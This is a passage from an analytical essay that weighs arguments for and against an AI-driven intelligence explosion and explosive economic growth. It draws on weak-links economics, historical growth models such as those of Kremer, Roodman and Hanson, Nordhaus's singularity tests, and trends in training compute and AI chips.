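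The mathematician Terence Tao described the same pattern in his field, in remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote. AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős, mostly the easiest, and about six hundred remained. Tao thought the next big advance in models might solve "a few more". OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 brought a jump, as the apple-picking model predicts, but a far larger one than Tao had suggested.

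A long period without progress on a problem doesn't show that the easy ideas are gone. For over two decades, computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's models found the core of a faster method on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the answer had apparently been within human reach all along.

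Matrix multiplication provides evidence for both sides. Decades of work had reduced the exponent, which describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, from 3 to about 2.37, but the improvements had become tiny and the field seemed to be running out of ideas. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI reached 2.25 in October, well below the point where progress had slowed. He also describes how it proved in November that no method can do better, which is a limit that even a more intelligent AI could not overcome.

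The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both let researchers check whether an idea worked. He estimates that an automated researcher, working day and night at ten times human speed, would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person.

Sceptics answer that a proof takes little computing power to check, while testing an idea about training may take weeks on thousands of chips. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests need little computing power, and badly at the main stage of training, where testing whether a change works at full scale needs a lot. A researcher who thought fifty times faster would not have any more chips for running these tests.

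AI has also done worse so far at research that is harder to check. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a project in which AI wrote 1,000 economics papers. An AI verifier found errors in all of them, and severe errors in 842. A separate review of 100 papers accepted by leading journals found at least one grave error in about a tenth of them, though the two exercises aren't directly comparable. Hanson doubts in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that excellence at mathematics and code will carry over far to other work.

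AI research falls between these cases. Researchers can measure whether a change improved a model, which is more than economists can usually do, but the measurement is slow and expensive. Patel is probably right about questions that small experiments can settle. The sceptics have a stronger case where a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

The mathematical results largely undermine the claim that ideas soon become too hard for AI to find. A stronger objection is that AI would have to find plenty of new ideas at every level of ability and test them with a limited stock of chips. If it found too few at any level, an acceleration that relied on AI alone would end. It could later resume, because people would keep working, companies would keep adding chips, and the next system might find more ideas. Diminishing returns therefore make a series of bursts and pauses more likely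 than either a single unbroken explosion or a permanent plateau just above human level.

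## The case that the wider world sets the pace

Some sceptics argue that diminishing returns would slow AI itself. Others accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but expect technology as a whole to advance only as fast as institutions, experiments and physical work allow. If the second group is right, software could go through an intelligence explosion while medicine, energy and manufacturing lagged far behind.

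### From invention to adaptation

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI to transform society on that scale and at a similar pace, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

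Their framework comes from research on how inventions spread, and it has four stages. Narayanan illustrated the stages with software in a World Bank talk that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | A language model that can write code | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | A code editor built around the model | Studies of how much it helps users | Being able to do a task is not the same as doing it reliably |
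| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need care |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A benchmark score is therefore evidence only about the top row. The bottom row is the slowest, and Narayanan explains why in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote address he reprinted in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which didn't work. The benefits took 40 years to arrive. Owners had to send power to wherever they needed it, rearrange the factory around the assembly line, and train and hire workers differently. Narayanan expects the same when companies buy AI agents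 as substitutes for employees. He thinks adaptation has not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

The newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also distinguishes access to AI from use of it. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users were using them on any given day. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan compared two estimates: 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old and use has grown, but there is still a gap between trying a tool and reorganizing work around it.

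Even heavy use of AI may achieve little if it speeds up the wrong part of a job. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often takes on tasks that earlier technology has already sped up, while the real obstacles lie elsewhere. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. In law, both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more arguments, which leaves neither better off.

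Slow adoption could hold back AI's abilities as well as its effects. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This argument is strongest for work where mistakes show up only in the real world. It barely applies to mathematics, where a computer can check millions of a model's answers without anyone adopting the model.

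### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned recursive self-improvement in their original essay. In September 2025 they explained that they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. For example, an AI can't exempt itself from a licensing law by rewriting its own code. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones, though he was not very worried about that happening.

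Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give much more weight to AI self-improvement. They announce a research organization, STABL, that will measure progress towards it. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organizational change will set the pace for society. The title refers to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously when they predict a century of progress within a few years, while people who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI often take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

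The 2025 essay used the obstacles mainly to explain why change would be slow, whereas the new one argues that discussion too often stops there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, people should ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could work differently. This is a sensible programme, but it weakens the forecast of slow change, because obstacles that reformers can remove don't limit the pace permanently, and better AI gives reformers more reason to remove them.

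Kapoor and colleagues doubt most forecasts of explosive progress because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 came after those tests, but they don't show that the gap has closed, because a proof is easier to check than most research.

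### Why the slowest task matters most

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five in the laboratory and then five in clinical trials. If AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the trials would still take five years, so development would be only twice as fast.

Medicine could still change by more than that. A company could develop a hundred drugs at once, each taking five years, if it could find enough patients for the trials. Faster research also makes reforming the trials more worthwhile. Cutting them from five years to two and a half would have saved a quarter of the total time before research sped up, but would save half afterwards.

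Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. They measure how well more of one task can make up for a lack of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is below 1, tasks are complements. Every task is then essential, and an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the economy's tasks unlimited, measured by what people now spend on them, and the rest stay as they are. Then:

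new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to different shares and elasticities. With σ at 0.5, it gives the same answer as the drug example.

| Share of tasks that AI makes unlimited | Output if σ is 0.2 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Up 0.5 per cent | Up 2 per cent | Up 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Up 19 per cent | 2 times | 16 times |
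| 90 per cent | Up 78 per cent | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99 per cent | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the software models, calls the scarce tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes his case. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Software makes up only about 2 per cent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would add little to output. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 per cent.

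That last figure depends heavily on σ. The formula gives a 19 per cent rise in output if σ is 0.2, but a doubling if σ is 0.5. One recent estimate puts the elasticity between labour and machinery at 0.4 to 0.5, though the elasticity between tasks may differ. The formula also assumes that displaced workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. If they could all move into those tasks and double the amount of work done, output would double again. Retraining accountants as nurses and builders would take years, so the assumption is more reasonable for the near future than for the long run.

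Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, test the idea on US history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving, businesses would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth from then to 2023. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated each year.

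This history suggests that making AI better at what it already does will matter less than extending it to new kinds of work. That is good evidence against a boom driven by better coding alone, but weaker evidence against one driven by human-level AI, which by definition could take over every kind of cognitive task and leave mainly physical and legal bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, in a preliminary paper whose numbers may change. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth explodes and modelled income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in that scenario, the explosion comes only after machines have taken over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly concludes that growth can't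 accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper had output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. The timing of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation sooner. At 13 per cent, the economy would double in under six years. Conversable Economist notes that income per person in the United States has grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Even what economists call a slow explosion would therefore be a dramatic change there.

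### The case for explosive economic growth

Advocates of explosive growth accept that a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the economy, but they expect machines to take over those tasks too. Their argument starts from the fact that a country can build more machines but can't manufacture more workers. If about a third of national income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26 per cent, because there are no extra people to work with them. Doubling both would double output.

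Once AI and robots can do all the work, a society can build its workforce as it builds any other kind of capital. Suppose the machines each year produce goods worth a third of their replacement cost, after paying for upkeep, and their owners spend 60 per cent of the proceeds on more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in under four years, without any new inventions. Some of the machines would also do research, and better technology would raise the output of every machine, so the growth rate itself would rise.

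Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument in 2023, asking whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but left some questions open, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in their survey of economic models, also take the possibility of explosive growth seriously.

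Work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones supports arguments on both sides. As Jones and Tonetti report, it showed that growth could be explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. It is also a standard source for the argument about bottlenecks. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites it to stress the difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them. Televisions and food have become cheap, while healthcare and education remain labour-intensive and take up a growing share of spending. As that share grows, slow progress in those services holds back the economy more.

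The dispute is therefore mainly about which tasks will be automated last and how long people will still be needed for them. Robots could in time do much of the nursing, building and repair work, but they could not create more land, and voters might keep some jobs for people by law. Such laws would be most effective if every large economy had them, because a country that let robots build power stations and chip factories could outgrow its rivals and put pressure on them to follow.

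Explosive economic growth does not require an intelligence explosion. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) describes an interview in which Erdil and Besiroglu called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. They stressed that AI needs hardware and many complementary innovations, which they thought would set the pace for decades, and they did not expect transformative AI before 2045.

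### What AI has done to output so far

There is a large gap between activity and results in the economy of 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The arithmetic used for drugs gives a rough interpretation of these results. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30 per cent rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. But the 2.8 figure comes from the largest effect they found, a 180 per cent increase in coding activity, and more activity doesn't always mean more finished code. Counting releases also misses improvements in quality and programs that companies write for their own use. Narayanan thinks such programs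 could become much more common.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues looked beyond software in a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains, and the survey came too early to capture much of what agents could do by the end of the year. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already set off a general acceleration.

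These results fit the weak-links model, but they would also fit the early years of a much larger change. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that a technology usually has little effect on an industry until it becomes useful enough to be worth adopting. Productivity in that industry then rises quickly for a short time. Its author, the economist Noah Smith, calls these bursts "little local Singularities" and cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. National growth may hardly change if AI reaches that threshold in one industry at a time. But if AI reaches it in many industries within a few years, growth could jump after a long period in which AI seemed to make little difference.

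### An acceleration confined to checkable work

The gap between AI's performance in mathematics and its effect on the economy might also last. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the economy rewards, and work out when narrow progress can accelerate while broad progress does not. This depends on how much each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency improves broad ability, and how that benefit changes as efficiency rises. If the benefit stays the same, however small it is, broad progress accelerates too. But suppose that with each doubling of efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 7 per cent and the benefit to broad ability falls by 10 per cent. Broad progress then slows by about 4 per cent with each doubling, even though research inside AI companies keeps speeding up.

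This could happen if existing training methods were enough to surpass people at optimizing code but other work lacked suitable data. A model can test a faster algorithm immediately and learn from the result, but it may take years to see whether advice about a company's strategy was right, and even then nobody can be sure what another strategy would have achieved. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress on checkable tasks could eventually spread to harder ones, so the split may not be permanent.

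An AI company can fund more research from its own revenue without waiting for the whole economy to change, but only if customers find its models useful. If the models' broad abilities stalled, revenue probably would too, and the company would struggle to pay for the computing power its research needs. A lack of revenue from the wider economy could therefore slow a narrow acceleration, even if the economy had no direct influence on the research.

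Slow economic growth would not make such an acceleration safe. Charles Jones warns that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay its benefits. Producing a drug requires every step to succeed, but one failure can bring down a complicated system. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great damage by breaking into the financial system, even if no factory or hospital had reorganized to use AI.

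## What the history of growth and technology shows

World economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, and people who expect AI to bring explosive growth often treat this as a precedent. Sceptics reply that growth stopped speeding up during the twentieth century, and that many technologies have needed ever more resources to keep improving. Both sides are partly right, but they disagree about why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating.

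### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration as a loop between people and ideas. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas. Better technology then feeds more people. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that for most of history extra food led to more people rather than higher incomes.

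In the simplest version of the model, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people, and population grows in step with technology. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.07 per cent from then until 1600, and by 2 per cent in the 1960s. Over the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

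His second test compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If the model is right, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have had better technology and denser populations by 1500.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
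|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Smallest | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculated that five regions had only a 1 in 120 chance of lining up in order of size by luck. But a larger continent also has more plants and animals to domesticate. His simplest equation, adjusted to fit the Old World, also predicts only about a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas.

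### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and forecast that population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of date was presumably a joke, but the curve typically missed the estimates by only 7 per cent. The three researchers calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the year to within 30 years.

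The table compares their equation with the actual population.

| Year | Their curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | About 205 | 8.3 |

World population stayed above the curve for decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that population fell below the curve only around 2000.

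The trend ended because people became richer and had fewer children, not because of famine or a lack of space. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Annual population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has more than halved since. If the pattern Kremer found had continued, today's population would be growing by over 4 per cent a year.

Kremer had expected the pattern to break. In the full version of his model, population growth has an upper limit, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people choose smaller families. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth says this broke the causal link from higher output to more workers. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

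Von Foerster's hyperbolic curve for world population fitted almost two thousand years of data but failed within about forty years of publication, which shows the risk of extending a hyperbola into the future. It failed, however, because of parents' decisions about how many children to have, and a company deciding how many copies of an AI to run has quite different reasons for its choice.

### Growth eras and a date for infinity

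Population is a poor guide to an economy's capacity once people grow richer, so later researchers used world output instead. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that output also grew faster as the economy got larger. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output has taken to double each time since the year 1. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and growth has been even slower since.

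*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides this history into eras of steady exponential growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate.

| Era | When it came to dominate | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | About 2020, after a slow transition | 6.3 years |
| A next era that follows the pattern | Perhaps within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

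Growth in each era was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson obtained the last row by applying past speed-ups to the industrial era. There are only three past speed-ups, and one of them, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies, is hardly an economic event.

The result also depends on how Hanson joins the eras. Another of his models fits the data almost as well, but puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The industrial row's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, but the world economy takes about 20 years to double. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the transition to industry was unfinished, but growth has not moved towards 12 per cent since he wrote. In another version of the paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster era.

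*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a single curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. Roodman estimates that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the model's median projection, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The modelled chance that this never happens is 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes that the equation is right, which is in doubt.

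Roodman himself pointed out the model's failures. When he fitted it only to earlier data, its estimates of output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 were too low, so the Industrial Revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around the trend. Since 1990 the model has predicted too much growth. The curve that ends in 2047 rises by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, whereas real output grew by roughly a fifth.

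Roodman never expected output to become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and his equation leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, the explosion in his simulation turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that AI is the most likely cause of another explosion. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) keeps the median date of 2047 and argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

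### Whether copied researchers would restart the loop

Advocates of explosive growth have a good answer to the twentieth-century slowdown. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains that models like Charles Jones's, in which steady growth requires a growing population, don't predict faster growth after 1880. But these models also imply that growth would accelerate if higher output led to more people. AI systems that do research could fill the role of those extra people, because a richer economy can buy more chips and run more copies.

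If so, more than a century of steady growth is weak evidence against a new acceleration. The new loop could also run much faster than the old one, since a company can copy an AI in minutes.

But the old loop was broader, because an extra person in Kremer's model could farm and build as well as invent. Copies of an AI restore the loop only for work that AI can do, and they need chips and electricity that people still have to supply. Human-level AI could restore the link between output and ideas long before it could replace people in farming, building and nursing.

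In the economic model of AI that does AI research, progress also accelerates only if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. Kremer's historical figures imply a value of 2. But he compared technology with the whole population, and in modern times the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population.

### What an eighteenfold effort bought

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that the effort behind each doubling of chip density had risen eighteenfold, a figure Thorstad used against Bostrom. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

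Research productivity fell in other fields too. Drug approvals per dollar of research fell more than fortyfold, according to the figures given earlier. The crop figures imply a milder decline, of roughly half in twenty years.

Sceptics infer that AI research will follow the same pattern, and that nobody can keep multiplying the effort. Advocates can use the same figures to point out how much progress the extra effort produced. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, and anything more than one would be enough for acceleration.

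For the US economy as a whole, the sceptics' reading fits much better. Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen. The next table puts the three histories on the same scale.

| What grew | Measure of effort | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Research effort on chips | About 5 |
| Technology over the long run | Population | 2 |
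| US productivity since the 1930s | Research effort across the economy | About a third |

These values lie on both sides of the threshold, so the fact that ideas get harder to find does not settle whether AI research would accelerate. The values differ partly because of the choice of unit. Chips look so good in the table because their progress is measured in transistors, but a chip with a thousand times as many transistors is not worth a thousand times as much to the economy. These measures, like Elo points in chess, do not show how much extra AI research an improvement makes possible.

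### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's reply

Kurzweil looked for acceleration on a much larger scale. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. To support it, he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the computer, taken from fifteen lists by different authors. The gaps between milestones shrink steadily toward the present, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line.

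The physicist Theodore Modis compiled milestone data that Kurzweil used, but he rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. He objected that the choice of milestones is subjective and that rapid growth tends to follow an S-curve. Thorstad cites him for the warning about S-curves.

The objection about choice is the more damaging one. Suppose a historian picks one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them shrink from 9,000 years to 900 to 90, so change appears to accelerate. A historian using the same method in 1800 would have found the same acceleration, with the singularity due in 1800. People remember recent events in more detail, so their lists will tend to show this pattern whether or not anything sped up. Using fifteen lists doesn't help much if they all share this bias.

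The S-curve objection is weaker. Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies level off, but expected a new one to take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. A long series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, so Modis would need to show that the whole series has a ceiling, not just that individual technologies do.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

In 2020 AI Impacts published a survey of sudden jumps in past technologies, covering 37 trends such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Many of the trends came from people's suggestions of where jumps might have happened, so jumps should be more common in the sample than in technology generally.

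Ten events clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at a stroke:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of structures
- the *Great Eastern*, for the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, for the speed of messages
- the Paris Gun of 1918, for the altitude that a man-made object reached
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, for the speed of crossing
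- the George Washington Bridge, for the length of a span
- the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power by weight
- the first intercontinental missile, for the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor that scientists discovered in 1987, for the temperature at which superconductivity works

Sudden jumps are therefore possible, but uncommon even in a sample that favours them. Several happened because someone paid for something unusually large, such as a longer bridge, which did not make the next one easier to build. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to a sudden takeoff, since they depend on a chain reaction and changed world politics within a few years. The jump in superconductors was equally clear, but most people have never noticed it, so a large jump on one measure is a poor guide to how much the world will change.

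### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an economic singularity was already approaching. In his model, computers and software improve by 10 per cent a year and can replace labour fairly easily (the elasticity of substitution is 1.25), whereas the weak-links argument treats the two as complements. Little seems to change at first, but information technology gradually comes to dominate the economy, and after about 70 years growth becomes extremely rapid, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

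This model implies six trends that should appear beforehand. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes what he found.

| If a singularity is approaching | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Outside computing, their prices fell slowly |
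| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It was slowly falling relative to output |
| Information technology makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century to dominate |
| Wages grow ever faster | Wage growth was slowing |

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of the six predictions as failures. The other two, on the shares of capital and information technology, point towards a distant singularity. Nordhaus projected that capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at roughly that point.

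Most of his data end around 2014. Since then the two favourable trends have probably strengthened. Labour's share of US business income fell to a record low in 2025, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for AI. US output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since the Second World War. The tests still show no general acceleration, but a projection to 2100 based on the slow trends of 2000–2014 now looks much less reliable.

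The tests provide the strongest evidence against a singularity that develops gradually over decades. Nordhaus kept the elasticity fixed, but human-level AI might change it within a few years by turning computers from tools that help researchers into replacements for them. Earlier figures for income shares could not be used to predict that change. An intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies could also be well advanced before it affected national wages. His results are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by 2014, but they are little help in predicting the effects of AI that can do a researcher's whole job.

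### How much the early numbers can bear

Most of the evidence for a long acceleration consists of guesses about the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

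Errors in early population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. Kremer's table puts the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average annual growth rose from 0.037 per cent before the year 1 to 0.061 per cent after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50 per cent higher, growth instead fell from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. Historians cannot rule out an error of that size. Hanson's eras also rely on uncertain early data, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

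A detailed reply to Garfinkel accepts that the data for these centuries are too uncertain to use, but argues that leaving them out changes little. Since 1500, where the data are better, growth rose over several centuries rather than in one step. A model with separate eras also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Roodman replies that any lasting tendency for the growth rate to rise with output leads to a singularity, even without the strict proportionality that Garfinkel's test required. He is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, but notes that Hanson's eras would also lead to a singularity if growth in each were a hundred times faster than in the last.

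Both sides also have very few precedents. Farming and industry are the only two economic transitions on this scale, and the likelihood of another depends on whether one counts by time or by economic growth. Two in about 12,000 years suggests a chance of less than 2 per cent in any given century. Hanson counted by growth instead. World output grew a few hundredfold in each earlier era, and by that standard the industrial era should have ended by the 1990s, which makes another transition overdue.

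The historical record shows that economic growth is not fixed at 3 per cent a year. World output grew by about a tenth of a per cent a year before 1500 and more than thirty times as fast in the twentieth century. People in 1500 had no reason to expect that rise, and another of the same size would have a precedent. Predicting when it would happen and what would cause it requires evidence about AI, because the historical evidence consists of only two transitions and a few guesses about ancient populations.

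## What trends in computing power and algorithms show

Researchers have more than a decade of measurements of AI itself. AI progress depends mainly on the computing power used to train models, the number of chips available worldwide to run AI, and the efficiency of the algorithms. All three have grown exponentially, but people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it draw opposite conclusions from this growth.

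### How fast the inputs have grown

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates, many of them from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing capacity | About 3.3 times, or a doubling every seven months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 to 10 times |
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times |

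Part of the growth in AI chips came from conditions that can't recur. Chip makers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could adapt them to AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but predicts that some of the advantages behind this growth will run out.

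Training runs also can't keep growing faster than the stock of chips. If the largest run grows 4.5 times a year and the stock grows 3.3 times, the run's share of all chips rises by about 36 per cent a year. OpenAI ran into a version of this limit in 2025. Each of its main GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to continue that pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, such a run would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. GPT-5 instead used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5 had.

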